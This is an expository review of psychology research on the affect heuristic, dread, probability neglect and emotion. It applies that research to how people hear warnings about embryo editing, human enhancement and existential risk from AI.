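# The affect heuristic and group identity in responses to warnings about AI and human enhancement

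## What a warning claims, and what affect is

The affect heuristic is a mental shortcut in which people judge how risky or beneficial something is by their overall good or bad feeling about it. Psychologists have studied it in opinions on nuclear power, pesticides and many other hazards. Researchers who study group identity examine how people's political and cultural loyalties shape which dangers they believe in. The affect heuristic and group loyalties both help explain why people often hear a statement about a danger as an expression of hostility.

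Take the sentence "Editing human embryos could pass errors on to later generations." The biology behind it is simple enough: a change to an early embryo's DNA can end up in the cells that later make eggs or sperm, and so in that person's children. Someone who hears the sentence may come away with any of five beliefs:

- Embryo editing carries a risk of heritable errors.
- Embryo editing is bad on balance.
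- Somebody should stop it.
- The scientists and companies behind it are at fault.
- The speaker belongs to the other side.

The speaker has asserted only a risk, and "could" leaves its probability open. To conclude that the technology is bad on balance, a listener also needs to know its benefits, such as sparing a family an inherited disease, and to have some way of weighing them against the risk. In the simplest form, if B is the value of the benefits, p the probability of the harm and L the size of the loss, the technology is bad on balance only when p × L is greater than B. A warning concerns only p and L. A call to stop needs further premises, such as that a ban would work, and would work better than more testing. Whether the makers are to blame depends on what they knew and how much care they took. A listener who infers the speaker's allegiance is guessing from the kind of people who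 usually talk this way. The speaker may even favor the technology, just as surgeons often list the ways an operation can go wrong while recommending it.

A warning is only a statement that a technology may cause serious harm. Some speakers mean more by it. A campaigner may give the same warning because she wants a ban, and a listener who infers this has understood her correctly. The question is how listeners get from the risk to the other four beliefs, including when the speaker holds none of them. Listeners can misread reassurance in the same way. A worried listener may hear "the error rate is low" as an endorsement of embryo editing, even though the speaker has not endorsed it.

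### Human enhancement and existential risk from AI

Human enhancement is the use of drugs, implants, gene editing or similar means to raise human capacities above the healthy norm, whereas treatment restores a capacity that illness or injury has reduced. The same stimulant can be a treatment for a patient with an attention disorder and an enhancement for a healthy student before an exam. Embryo editing can be either, depending on whether the parents want to remove a disease gene or to have an unusually tall child.

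Existential risk from AI is the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. One common argument for it is that developers could build a system that outperforms people at most tasks and has goals they did not intend, and notice only when they can no longer correct it or switch it off. People who take the argument seriously differ widely on how probable this is and what to do about it. Some want AI development to stop, while others work in it.

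Hardly any listener has direct experience of an inherited gene-editing error or of an AI system beyond human control, so listeners must base their judgements about either on something else, possibly feeling.

### Affect, emotion, mood and heuristic

The affect that matters for risk is the quick sense that something is good or bad, which a person feels before or without deliberate reasoning. In *The affect heuristic*, Slovic, Finucane and colleagues (2007) add that the person need not be conscious of it, and invite readers to notice how quickly a feeling comes with the word "treasure" or "hate". In *Risk as Analysis and Risk as Feelings*, Slovic, Finucane and colleagues (2003) describe affect as a "faint whisper of emotion" to distinguish it from outright fear.

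*The Arithmetic of Emotion* (Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues, 2016) defines an emotion as relatively intense and about something, and a mood as mild, fairly stable and about nothing in particular. For example, a parent's dread of what gene editing might do to her child is an emotion, while feeling low all morning about nothing in particular is a mood.

Not every psychologist uses the words this way. Beedie, Terry and Lane, in *Distinctions between emotion and mood*, found that, in 65 academic contributions, 62% of authors separated the two by how long they last and 41% by whether they are about something. Among 106 people outside academia, the most common answer was what caused the feeling. Rust (2026), in *Emotions, Moods, and Affective States*, still finds broad agreement on only one point, that all these states have a valence, meaning they are pleasant or unpleasant. One popular textbook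 treats "emotion" and "affect" as interchangeable, other schemes use "affect" as the umbrella term, and some researchers reserve "emotion" for conscious experience.

Västfjäll and colleagues call a feeling about the thing being judged integral affect and a feeling from some other source incidental affect. People can mistake the second for the first. In one well-known experiment they describe, a mood that came from reading a newspaper article changed the risk judgements people made afterwards. In another, mood stopped having an influence once participants realised that something irrelevant, such as a rainy day, had caused it. Chronically anxious people, however, went on relying on their mood even after researchers had pointed out its source. So a listener who is already uneasy for private reasons may mistake that unease for a reaction to embryo editing.

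A heuristic is a rule of thumb that replaces a hard judgement with an easy one. The best-known example is availability, in which people estimate how common something is by how easily instances come to mind. Judging how dangerous a technology is means weighing probabilities and consequences with missing data, while judging how one feels about it is easy. Slovic and colleagues suggest that people consult a mental "affect pool" of positive and negative tags instead of reviewing the pros and cons, especially when the decision is complex or mental resources are scarce. This shortcut can give the right answer, depending on where the tags came from.

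### Where the idea came from

In *Feeling and Thinking* (1980), the social psychologist Robert Zajonc argued that people can like or dislike an object before they analyze it, and with very little knowledge of it. Most psychologists at the time thought that a person first identifies an object, examines its features and weighs them, and only then likes or dislikes it. Zajonc limited his claim to liking and disliking, and set aside anger, guilt, shame and surprise.

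His main evidence came from the mere exposure effect, the tendency to like things more after encountering them repeatedly. Zajonc and a colleague flashed irregular polygons at 24 people for one millisecond each. The participants then saw pairs of shapes and said which one they liked better and which one they had seen before. They recognised the old shape 48% of the time, about what guessing would give, but preferred it 60% of the time. Sixteen of the 24 preferred the old shapes, while only five recognised them at better than chance.

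The experiment does not show feeling without any mental processing, since Zajonc acknowledges that some discrimination must have taken place below awareness. Participants made their liking judgements faster than their recognition judgements, but the difference was only of borderline significance, and a 1909 study had found no such advantage. A spoken warning is also very different from a polygon, because a listener has to understand the words before reacting to them. The finding plausibly applies more narrowly, to phrases many people already know, such as "embryo editing" and "AI", because a listener can have a feeling about the phrase before weighing the particular claim.

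Such a feeling can also outlast the reason for it. In an experiment that Slovic and colleagues recount, people learned Chinese characters with English meanings, half of them pleasant ("beauty") and half unpleasant ("disease"), and then preferred the characters with pleasant meanings 70% of the time. The experimenters then told them that the true meanings were neutral words such as "desk" and "linen". The participants learned these meanings but still preferred the same characters.

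Zajonc's work leaves open whether decisions would be better without feeling. The neurologist Antonio Damasio thought they would be worse. His argument began with patients who had damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, in the frontal lobes above the eye sockets. One of them, known as EVR, scored normally or better on tests of intellect after a brain tumour but could no longer plan ahead, and tended to choose unsuitable friends and business partners. Damasio proposed that experience attaches bodily feelings, which he called somatic markers, to the outcomes a person imagines. A bad feeling about an option works as an alarm and a good one as an incentive, which leaves fewer options to compare through deliberate reasoning. On his account, patients like EVR could still reason but no longer had these markers to guide their choices.

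The test was a card game, the Iowa Gambling Task. Players choose 100 cards from four decks. Two decks pay $100 a card, but their penalties leave the player $250 down after every ten cards. The other two pay $50 a card and leave the player $250 up. Healthy players gradually moved to the $50 decks, but six patients with the brain damage did not. In a later study, healthy players began to sweat slightly before they reached for a risky deck, and patients did not. In a further study, half of the patients could eventually explain which decks were bad but still chose badly.

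Many researchers found this persuasive, but Dunn, Dalgleish and Lawrence (2006) did not. In *The somatic marker hypothesis*, they argue that players may be able to work out the payoffs consciously, that the skin responses can be interpreted in more than one way, and that there is little evidence that bodily signals cause the better choices. They conclude that the hypothesis needs more empirical support to remain tenable. The affect heuristic does not depend on this hypothesis, because people may judge risks by how they feel whether or not the feeling starts in the body. The experiments on perceived risks and benefits directly test whether people judge risks this way.

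Slovic and colleagues drew on Zajonc and Damasio to distinguish "risk as feelings", the fast, intuitive reaction to danger, from "risk as analysis", the use of logic, evidence and scientific deliberation to deal with it. They adapted a comparison of these two modes of thought from the psychologist Seymour Epstein, but renamed his "rational system" the "analytic system" because they thought both modes contain a good deal of rationality. In their view, the two modes operate continually and interact. Slovic and colleagues call the result of a clash between instinct and scientific analysis "risk as politics".

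The phrase has a second meaning in the literature. *Risk as Feelings* (Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues, 2001) focuses on cases in which a person's feelings about a risk differ from her own assessment of it. Many people fear flying while knowing that a crash is highly unlikely, and feel little fear in a car. The paper argues that in such cases the feeling often drives what people do. The affect heuristic is mainly about feelings that shape the estimate of a risk, whereas in Loewenstein's cases the estimate may be sound and people still act against it. People can respond to a warning in either way. One listener thinks a gene-editing error is likely because she dislikes gene editing, while another agrees that an error is very unlikely but still recoils.

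### Correlation and effect size

Much of the evidence on these questions comes as correlations. A correlation, written r, is a number between −1 and +1 that expresses how closely two quantities go together. At +1 the points on a graph lie exactly on a rising straight line, at −1 they lie on a falling one, and at 0 there is no straight-line relationship. Zajonc and a colleague, for example, took Japanese characters that participants did not remember seeing and compared how often each had appeared with how attractive people found it. The correlations were 0.43 in one experiment and 0.50 in another. Slovic and colleagues found a negative correlation when they asked toxicologists to rate chemicals from bad to good and to judge the risk of a very small exposure to each. The better a toxicologist rated a chemical, the lower the risk they tended to see, with a median correlation of −0.50. Squaring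 a correlation gives the share of variation in one quantity that is associated with the other, so a correlation of 0.50 or −0.50 corresponds to a quarter of the variation.

Correlation does not settle what causes what. A toxicologist may think a chemical risky because she dislikes it, or dislike it because she thinks it risky, or have read something that produced both opinions. Experiments give better evidence of cause because the researcher changes one thing and observes the other. Zajonc regarded his own character studies as correlational, and put more weight on an experiment in which people heard short melodies in one ear while following a story in the other. The distraction reduced their recognition of the melodies nearly to chance, but they still liked those melodies better than new ones.

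An effect size is a measure of how large a difference or relationship is. Correlations and differences in percentage points are two kinds. Slovic and colleagues report that when forensic psychologists and psychiatrists read that "20 out of every 100" patients like Mr Jones would commit a violent act, 41% refused to discharge him. When they read that such patients had a "20% chance" of doing so, 21% refused. The effect of the wording was 20 percentage points. Saying that the first wording nearly doubled refusals is equally true but makes the effect sound bigger.

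Researchers often use Cohen's d to compare two groups' scores on a scale. It is the difference between the group averages divided by the standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance of individual scores from their average. If one group rates a risk at 60 out of 100 and another at 50, and the standard deviation is 20, then d is 0.5. By a rough convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. A statistically significant result is one that chance alone would rarely produce, but it can mean very little in practice. In a survey of 10,000 people, even a gap of two or three percentage points can be significant. Two groups also overlap a great deal when the effect is medium. With a d of 0.5 and scores that follow a bell curve, about three in ten members of the more worried group are less worried than the average member of the other group.

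## How liking or disliking a technology shapes its perceived risks and benefits

A warning about a technology usually contains no information about its benefits. Yet in surveys going back to the 1970s, people who rate a technology's risks as high tend to rate its benefits as low, and vice versa. Psychologists call this the inverse relationship, and the affect heuristic is the best-known explanation for it.

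### Risk and benefit in the world and in people's ratings

Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) give the example of roller blades in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*. The benefit is fun, and the risk is a collision with a car. A person can know how much fun skating is without knowing how often skaters get hurt, which suggests that risk and benefit should be more or less unrelated.

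Finucane and colleagues expect technologies' actual risks and benefits to be positively correlated. People will often keep a very useful technology whether it is dangerous or safe, but a dangerous and nearly useless one is likely to be banned. Among the technologies that remain, the riskier ones will therefore tend to be more useful. Finucane and colleagues do not test this hypothesis, and cigarettes are an obvious exception.

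People tend to rate risk and benefit as inversely related. They see smoking, alcohol and food additives as high in risk and fairly low in benefit, and vaccines, antibiotics and X-rays as the opposite. In *A psychological study of the inverse relationship*, Alhakami and Slovic (1994) examined this pattern with two measures and concluded that it was robust. They also found that people who liked an activity or technology tended to judge its risks as low and its benefits as high, while people who disliked it did the opposite.

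Researchers can calculate the correlation between perceived risk and perceived benefit in two ways. Suppose 50 people each rate the risk and benefit of 20 technologies. A researcher can average the ratings for each technology, then correlate average risk with average benefit across the 20 technologies. A negative correlation may then partly reflect real differences between the technologies, because cigarettes do a great deal of harm for little benefit and vaccines do the reverse. She can also take a single technology, such as nuclear power, and correlate the 50 people's risk and benefit ratings of it. Nuclear power has only one actual level of risk and one of benefit, so a negative correlation here must come from differences among the people, which makes it better evidence about how people judge.

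### How one feeling could produce the pattern

Finucane and colleagues proposed that people use the same feeling about a technology to judge both its risks and its benefits. A person who dislikes nuclear power would therefore rate its risk as high and its benefit as low. This would produce a negative correlation between perceived risk and perceived benefit, whose strength can be calculated with simple algebra.

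Let A be a person's feeling about nuclear power, from bad to good, R the risk they perceive and B the benefit they perceive. Put all three on a standard scale, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across people, and suppose that

R = −aA + e

B = bA + f

Here a and b are numbers between 0 and 1 that measure how much each rating depends on feeling, while e and f stand for everything else that affects the ratings, such as knowledge and guesswork. On a standard scale, the correlation between R and B is the average of their product across people. That product expands to −abA² − aAf + bAe + ef. The average of A² is 1. If e and f are independent of A and of each other, the other three terms average 0, and the correlation is −ab.

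With a = b = 0.6, the correlation is −0.36. Feeling then accounts for 36% of the variation in each rating (0.6 squared), and the other 64% could reflect what people know about the risks and benefits separately.

The calculation assumes that nothing else connects the two ratings, which may be wrong. For example, people may know that powerful technologies are often both useful and dangerous. In that case e and f have a positive correlation, c, and the correlation between the ratings becomes −ab + c√(1 − a²)√(1 − b²). With a = b = 0.6 and c at about 0.56, a researcher would find no correlation between the ratings even though feeling had shaped both.

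The formula also holds if A is any other shared influence, such as trust in the nuclear industry. So a negative correlation alone cannot show that the shared influence is a feeling.

### Judging against the clock

If feeling is fast and analysis is slow, people in a hurry should rely more on feeling. That would make a and b in the formula larger and the inverse relationship stronger. Finucane and colleagues tested this on 54 psychology students at the University of Western Australia, who rated the risks and benefits to Australian society of 23 items, from bicycles to nuclear power plants. Twenty-eight of them had 5.2 seconds for each rating. A clock on the screen turned from green to red, and if time ran out, the computer beeped until they answered. The other 26 had no time limit.

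For each item, the researchers correlated perceived risk with perceived benefit across participants. The average correlation was −0.37 under time pressure and −0.12 without it. For alcoholic drinks it was −0.71 under time pressure and 0.07 without, and for nuclear power −0.30 and −0.07. If a and b are equal, the averages imply that both were about 0.35 without time pressure and about 0.61 with it.

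The groups were small, however. With 28 people, a correlation of −0.37 for a single item is compatible with true values from about −0.65 to 0. Finucane and colleagues also calculated a correlation for each student across the items, leaving out cigarettes and solar power because their ratings were extreme. These correlations averaged −0.45 under time pressure and −0.33 without it. The difference was borderline significant (p = 0.05) on a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. The usual two-tailed test would have given about 0.1. The time pressure was also mild. Students under time pressure averaged 101 seconds for all their risk ratings and the others averaged 127, a difference of about one second per item.

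### Telling people about only one side

In a second experiment, Finucane and colleagues changed what people knew. More than 200 students at the University of Oregon rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales. They then read a short text about each technology and rated it again. Each group's texts made only one of four claims: that the risks were high, that the risks were low, that the benefits were high or that the benefits were low. The low-risk text on nuclear power described the industry's safety record and the federal regulators at every plant, but did not discuss the benefits of nuclear power.

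Finucane and colleagues reasoned that people who judged a technology's risks and benefits separately would change only the judgement they had read about. If one feeling shapes both judgements, the other should change too. The table shows the four predictions and the average changes reported in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues, 2022), a replication of the experiment.

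| What people read | Predicted effect on the other judgement | Average change in the replication, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Risk is high | Perceived benefit falls | −1.01 |
| Risk is low | Perceived benefit rises | +0.74 |
| Benefit is high | Perceived risk falls | −0.62 |
| Benefit is low | Perceived risk rises | −0.14 |

In the original experiment, the low-risk text on nuclear power reduced perceived risk from 7.48 to 6.61 and raised perceived benefit from 5.25 to 6.02. The judgement that the text did not address moved as predicted in ten of the 12 combinations of text and technology. Individual answers were much less consistent. The texts shifted the judgement they addressed in the intended direction only half the time. When they did, the other judgement moved as predicted in 45% of cases, stayed the same in 31% and moved the opposite way in 23%.

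The replication, first published online in 2021, was much larger, with 1,552 participants split evenly between the United States and the United Kingdom. Efendic and colleagues kept the original texts, registered their plans in advance and used a statistical model that accounted for repeated ratings from the same person. Three of the four predictions held. In the fourth case, reading that a technology had few benefits lowered its perceived benefits but did not raise its perceived risk. The two exceptions in the original experiment had also come from low-benefit texts.

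Efendic and colleagues suggest that people may not feel much when they learn that a technology has limited usefulness. Alternatively, people may know that useless technologies are seldom very dangerous, which may offset the feeling. In that case, c in the formula would be positive.

The high-risk text, in effect a warning, produced the largest change in the table. Its only claim was that the risks were high, but readers also lowered their estimate of the benefits by a full point. In this way, people can go from "this carries a risk" to "this is bad on balance" without suspecting the speaker. Supporters of a technology may therefore be right to expect a warning to damage its reputation, even when the speaker does not intend this. Promotion has the opposite effect. Participants who read only about benefits came to see the technologies as less risky, although they had learned nothing about safety.

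### Whether feeling is the cause

Efendic and colleagues acknowledge that neither their study nor the original showed affect to be the mediator, meaning that the text changed people's feelings and those feelings then changed the judgement the text did not address. Neither team asked participants how they felt about the three technologies. In an exploratory analysis, Efendic and colleagues found that the change in the judgement a text did address statistically explained some of the change in the other judgement, but the same result would appear if people simply reasoned from risk to benefit.

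The American participants reported their current mood. The inverse relationship between perceived risks and benefits was somewhat stronger among those in a better mood. Earlier researchers had found a stronger relationship after putting people in a bad mood, so the findings on mood do not clearly support the affect explanation. Few of the American participants were in a bad mood, which makes the results harder to compare.

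When asked about risk, people may instead be reporting the net balance of risk and benefit. In *Perceived Risk, Dread, and Benefits*, Gregory and Mendelsohn (1993) reanalysed ratings that 175 people gave in the late 1970s, trying to predict the average perceived risk of 84 products, technologies and activities from features such as expected deaths and effects on future generations. With these features held constant, people still gave lower risk ratings to things that brought them more pleasure, and economic benefits had a similar but weaker effect. Gregory and Mendelsohn concluded that risk ratings partly express whether people think something leaves them better or worse off. Someone who uses "risky" this way will naturally hear "embryo editing is risky" as "embryo editing is bad on balance".

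The experiments by Finucane and colleagues are only partial evidence against the explanation that people answer questions about both risk and benefit by reporting a technology's net balance. Working out a net balance takes effort, so if people do this, time pressure should weaken the inverse relationship between perceived risk and benefit, but it appeared to strengthen the relationship. The results from the texts participants read are less decisive, because the net-balance explanation and the affect heuristic both predict that new information about risk will change both answers. The failed low-benefit prediction is a problem for both explanations, because a technology with fewer benefits also has a worse net balance.

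Activities rated as riskier tend to be rated as less beneficial, even when different people rate the risks and the benefits. In *The Affect Heuristic and Risk Perception*, Skagerlund, Forsblad and colleagues (2020) asked Swedish adults about 64 activities, including surgery, skydiving and buying stocks. One group of about 190 people rated only the risks and another rated only the benefits. The correlation between the two groups' average ratings was −0.86, almost the same as the −0.85 in a group that rated both, so the pattern does not depend on people trying to make their own answers consistent. Some of it may reflect real differences between the activities, since the list included both taking ecstasy and vaccination. People who rated only risk could also have taken benefits into account and given a net balance. In a second study, the strength of the inverse relationship varied with cognitive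 reflection, the ability to notice and override an intuitive error.

Availability, the ease with which examples come to mind, could also explain these results. The high-risk text on nuclear power mentioned Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, and a reader thinking about reactor accidents may find it harder to think of benefits. Efendic and colleagues point to more recent research in which prompting people to recall examples affected risk judgements more than changing their feelings did. The two effects are hard to separate. In another experiment Efendic and colleagues cite, people who saw photographs of houses in flooded regions perceived more risk, but the photographs could have upset them or given them vivid examples. Finucane and colleagues suggest that availability may work partly through feeling, because the examples people recall may evoke feelings.

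Some of the effect may come from the wording. Efendic and colleagues note that people may understand "risky" as "bad" and "beneficial" as "good", so the two ratings would overlap in meaning. Participants may also have inferred lower benefits from the information about risks. The high-risk text on nuclear power explained that the waste will need storage and protection for thousands of years. That costs money, so a reader could reasonably conclude that nuclear power is less beneficial than it first appeared.

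The direction of influence is also uncertain. *On the relationship between personal experience, affect and risk perception* points out that much of the research assumes that affect drives perceived risk and not the reverse. The experiments with texts are good evidence that information about risks changes what people think of benefits. Feeling is a plausible reason, especially since people in earlier experiments kept liking Chinese characters after learning that the pleasant meanings were false, but the evidence does not yet rule out other explanations.

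### Familiar and unfamiliar things

If people rely on their feelings when they know little about something, the inverse relationship should be stronger for unfamiliar things. The psychologist Yoav Ganzach found such a difference in finance, in *Judging Risk and Return of Financial Assets* (2000). Investors normally demand a higher expected return for taking more risk, so the two should rise together. People's judgements of familiar assets followed this rule. With unfamiliar assets, people tended to expect high returns and low risk from those they thought good, and the reverse from those they thought bad. Ganzach proposed that they based both judgements on their general attitude to the asset.

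Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for arguing that advanced AI could cause human extinction, applied research on the affect heuristic to global catastrophes in *Cognitive Biases Potentially Affecting Judgment of Global Risks* (2008). Nobody has experienced a catastrophe that ends civilization. If such risks resemble the unfamiliar assets Ganzach studied, general attitudes should strongly influence how people judge them. An enthusiast may think AI is safe because it seems useful, while someone who dislikes AI may think it is useless because it seems dangerous. This is an argument by analogy, however, because Ganzach studied investments, and Finucane and colleagues studied everyday hazards and established technologies.

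### The pattern in opinions about AI

Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, looked for the pattern in a representative sample of 1,100 people in Germany. They wrote 71 statements about what AI might do in the next decade, such as carry out medical diagnoses or determine warfare. Each participant rated a random 15 of them for likelihood, risk, usefulness and how positive or negative they seemed overall.

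Average perceived risk and average perceived benefit were inversely related across the 71 statements, with a correlation of −0.52. The correlation across participants was −0.64, so people who saw more risk in AI generally also saw less benefit in it.

Using the overall rating in place of A gives a rough check of the shared-feeling formula. Across participants, the overall rating correlated −0.75 with perceived risk and 0.87 with perceived benefit. The product is −0.65, very close to the actual correlation of −0.64 between perceived risk and benefit. A single general attitude to AI would therefore be enough to explain why people who see more risk see less benefit. The formula works less well across the statements, where it gives −0.72 and the actual correlation was −0.52.

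An important weakness of this check is that Brauner and colleagues asked whether people viewed each development as positive or negative, and people could have answered by weighing its risks against its benefits. In the averages for the 71 statements, perceived risk and benefit together accounted for about 96% of the variation in the overall rating, with benefit counting for more. This is what one would expect if people had weighed the two, so the survey cannot show whether their feelings shaped their judgments of risk and benefit or resulted from them.

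The statements themselves also account for some of the correlation. "AI is misused by criminals" describes a harm and "AI improves our health" describes a benefit, so people would rate them differently whatever they felt about AI. Other statements did not fit the pattern. Participants thought AI creating valuable works of art would be among the least risky and least useful developments. Like the low-benefit texts, this suggests people can think something useless without thinking it dangerous.

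Participants' overall rating of a development was also almost unrelated to how likely they thought it was, with a correlation of only 0.05 across statements. For example, they strongly expected criminals to misuse AI and strongly disliked the prospect. Brauner and colleagues also found no significant link between the two ratings across participants. At least in this survey, then, people's attitudes were more closely related to whether they called something risky or useful than to whether they believed it would happen. A listener might accept that a harm is probable and still disagree with the speaker about how much the technology is worth.

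If a single attitude shapes both ratings, the same characteristics should predict both. The German survey often seemed to fit this pattern. Older participants saw more risk and less benefit in AI, and participants who felt better prepared to use AI saw less risk and more benefit. *LLMs for health* (2026), a survey about using AI chatbots for health questions, had more mixed results. People who had used chatbots and people with more trust in institutions saw greater benefits, while people with more education and people on the political left saw greater risks.

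Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI*, argue that a single rating of risk cannot show what the perceived risk is based on. Someone who rates AI decisions in court as risky may be thinking of wrongful convictions, discrimination or a lack of empathy. The researchers asked 488 people in Germany about using generative AI for legal advice and for settling disputes. Participants identified many risks and benefits and weighed them against each other in complex ways. Evidently people can consider risk and benefit separately when asked to explain their views, even if a quick rating shows little of this.

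Liking or disliking a technology may influence experts' judgments too. Petrova (2026), writing for the psychology news site PsyPost, describes a newer survey in which Brauner and colleagues found technical experts more optimistic about AI than the public, and more inclined to put its benefits ahead of its hazards. The experts may have better information, but they may also see less danger in AI because they like it, much as toxicologists saw less risk in the chemicals they rated more favorably.

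## What fear and anger do to a warning

Fear and anger both feel bad, but some evidence suggests that frightened and angry people respond differently to a warning. That evidence is weaker than it once looked. If it holds, people do not judge danger only by how good or bad they feel. Their response also depends on the kind of danger, how likely it is, and whether they think they can do anything about it.

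### Dread and the unknown

In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues tried to explain why some hazards worry people more than deadlier ones do. They asked members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon, and their husbands, about 30 activities and technologies, from swimming to nuclear power. Some participants judged the risk of dying from each item and others judged its benefits to society. They gave the lowest item a 10 and scored the rest in proportion, so a 20 meant twice as risky or beneficial.

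Everyone then rated each item on nine seven-point scales:

- whether people take on the risk voluntarily
- whether it kills immediately or later
- how well the people exposed to it understand it
- how well scientists understand it
- whether skill or care can prevent harm
- how new it is
- whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers
- whether people have learned to live with it or dread it
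- how likely a mishap is to be fatal

Many of these ratings were correlated. Hazards that seemed new, for example, also tended to seem poorly understood. Fischhoff and colleagues used factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for a few underlying scores that can roughly reproduce the full list of ratings, and found that two scores were enough. One, which researchers now call "unknown risk", was high for hazards rated as new, poorly understood and slow to cause harm. The other, "dread risk", was high for hazards rated as catastrophic, fatal and dreaded. In later studies, dread risk also included a lack of control.

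Slovic described a larger study, of 81 hazards, in *Perception of Risk* (1987). DNA technology was among the least known hazards, and nuclear reactor accidents were among the most dreaded. The more dread a hazard aroused, the higher laypeople rated its risk and the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it. Experts' risk ratings followed expected yearly deaths more closely.

A new technology that could cause a catastrophe should score high on both dimensions. People who worry about existential risk from AI describe it as new, poorly understood, involuntary, hard to control and fatal to enormous numbers of people. A high score for this risk is a prediction, because neither study covered AI.

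Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the 1978 study with 75 Americans recruited online in 2013. People ranked the 30 risks in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.83 between the two studies. The same two dimensions accounted for 84% of the variation in the nine ratings, and dread's share rose from 21% to 37%. Nuclear power was still the most dreaded item, but it had fallen from an outlier on unknown risk to tenth place, which suggests that people can still dread a technology after it becomes familiar.

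Perceived risk rose by about 4.4 points for each point of dread but, surprisingly, fell by about 4.5 for each point of unknown risk, so people saw less danger in hazards they thought poorly understood. The choice of items probably explains some of this. Participants thought that food colouring was the item people understood least, and that scientists understood all 30 items fairly well. None of the items resembled a technology whose dangers are still speculative. However, in a separate analysis of all nine scales at once, newer hazards received higher risk ratings. With nine overlapping scales and only 30 hazards, the study cannot isolate the effect of novelty.

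The survey also shows how much a single good-or-bad feeling leaves out. Smoking and fire fighting received the same average risk score, 56, but fire fighting scored 59 for benefit and smoking only 13. Across the 30 items, perceived risk and benefit were almost unrelated, whereas Skagerlund and colleagues found a strong inverse relationship in Sweden. The American participants were told to ignore benefits when judging risks and risks when judging benefits, which may have helped them separate the two. The sample was also small. In a later review of another team's plan to repeat the 1978 study, Fox-Glassman wrote that her study may have lacked the statistical power to detect a relationship. She added that people judge a risk against whatever other risks are on their minds, so ratings made decades apart are hard to compare.

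Participants also said how much safer, if at all, each item would have to become to be acceptable. In 1978, people had wanted larger reductions for the risks they rated higher, with correlations of 0.66 and 0.75 in the two groups. In 2013, the correlations were only 0.19 and 0.25, and neither was statistically significant. This might mean that people had become less inclined to want something done about a risk because they rated it high. But they may also have found the question confusing, since the people who had rated risks wanted skiing to be 12 times safer but accepted handguns, the item they thought riskiest, as they were.

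The dread scale is also limited because participants rated whether people in general dread a hazard, so someone could give nuclear power a 7 while feeling calm. Loewenstein and colleagues distinguish anticipatory emotions, which a person feels now in response to a risk, from anticipated emotions, which she expects to feel if things turn out badly. They propose that anticipatory emotions also depend on how soon a danger will arrive, even when the timing does not change the person's estimate of its size. Someone could therefore agree that AI might cause a catastrophe in 30 years, and rate it as dreadful, without being afraid.

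### Small chances of terrible outcomes

Warnings about disasters often concern improbable events. If people's concern followed the expected loss, which is the probability times the size of the loss (p × L), then cutting the probability to a tenth would also cut their concern to a tenth. In *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (2001), Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee tested whether people's valuations change in proportion to probability in this way.

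In one experiment, people said how much they would pay to avoid a chance of losing $20. The median answer was $1 when the chance was 1% and $18 when it was 99%. Other people said how much they would pay to avoid a chance of a painful but harmless electric shock. Their median answer rose by less than half, from $7 at 1% to $10 at 99%.

Rottenstreich and Hsee explained this by proposing that people respond to an emotionally charged outcome by imagining it, and that the image of a shock is about equally unpleasant whether the chance is 1% or 99%, so the probability has little effect on their response. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein later called this tendency probability neglect. Loewenstein and colleagues similarly propose that feelings don't respond to probabilities the way deliberate judgements do.

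People can also be insensitive to probability when the outcome is pleasant. When Rottenstreich and Hsee offered people an imaginary choice between $50 and a kiss from their favourite film star, most preferred the cash if they were certain to get what they chose. When they had only a 1% chance of getting it, most preferred the kiss. Hopes that AI will cure every disease could be as insensitive to probability as fears that it will kill everyone.

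The choices were hypothetical and the stakes were small. Money is also easier to multiply by a probability than a shock or a kiss, so some of the difference may come from arithmetic rather than feeling. Still, if the finding carries over to warnings, a speaker who says that AI has a 1% chance of causing human extinction may frighten listeners about as much as one who says 50%. Listeners may then think both hold the same view, although the two speakers could reasonably disagree about almost every policy.

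Probability neglect means that a person's concern about a disaster does not change when its probability does. Someone who takes probability into account can still be very concerned about an unlikely disaster, because with a world population of eight billion, a one-in-a-thousand chance of human extinction corresponds to eight million expected deaths. A person who dismisses the danger also neglects probability if he would be equally unmoved by a chance of one in a million and one in ten.

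### Fear compared with anger

In *Fear, anger, and risk*, Lerner and Keltner (2001) argued that fear makes people see more risk and anger makes them see less. In their appraisal-tendency framework, each emotion comes with a way of interpreting events that people carry over to unrelated matters. Frightened people feel that the situation is uncertain and outside their control, so they expect other things to go wrong too. Angry people feel sure about what has happened and able to influence what comes next, so they expect to cope.

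Lerner and Keltner ran four studies. In one, 75 students chose between a policy that would save a fixed number of people from a disease and a gamble that might save everyone or no one. Students who were fearful by temperament tended to avoid the gamble, while those prone to anger were more willing to take it. In another, 601 students estimated their chances of experiencing events such as a heart attack or a good job offer. Fearful students were pessimistic, but angry students were optimistic, much like happy ones. In a third study, of 118 people, fearful and angry people differed most on events whose certainty and controllability were ambiguous. In the fourth, Lerner and Keltner made people afraid or angry, and again reported that the two emotions had opposite effects.

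Some of this evidence was weak. A few of the results in the first and third studies had p-values between 0.05 and 0.08 and counted as significant only because the tests were one-tailed. In the third study, Lerner and Keltner also sorted people into fearful, angry and happy groups, which discarded information about everyone in between.

In *Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments*, Lu, Efendic and Feldman (2025) repeated the first three studies with 780 American adults. They submitted their plan for peer review before collecting data. Participants filled in questionnaires about how fearful, angry, happy and hopeful they usually were, estimated how likely 23 events were to happen to them compared with other people of the same age and gender, and chose between safe and risky responses to a pandemic.

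More fearful people were less optimistic, as predicted, with a correlation of −0.39. Angrier people were predicted to be more optimistic but were slightly less so, with a correlation of −0.15. However, people who are often angry also tend to be fearful and unhappy, and when Lu and colleagues controlled for fear and happiness, angrier people were more optimistic. The finding therefore applies to people who are angrier than others but equally fearful and happy, not to angry people in general.

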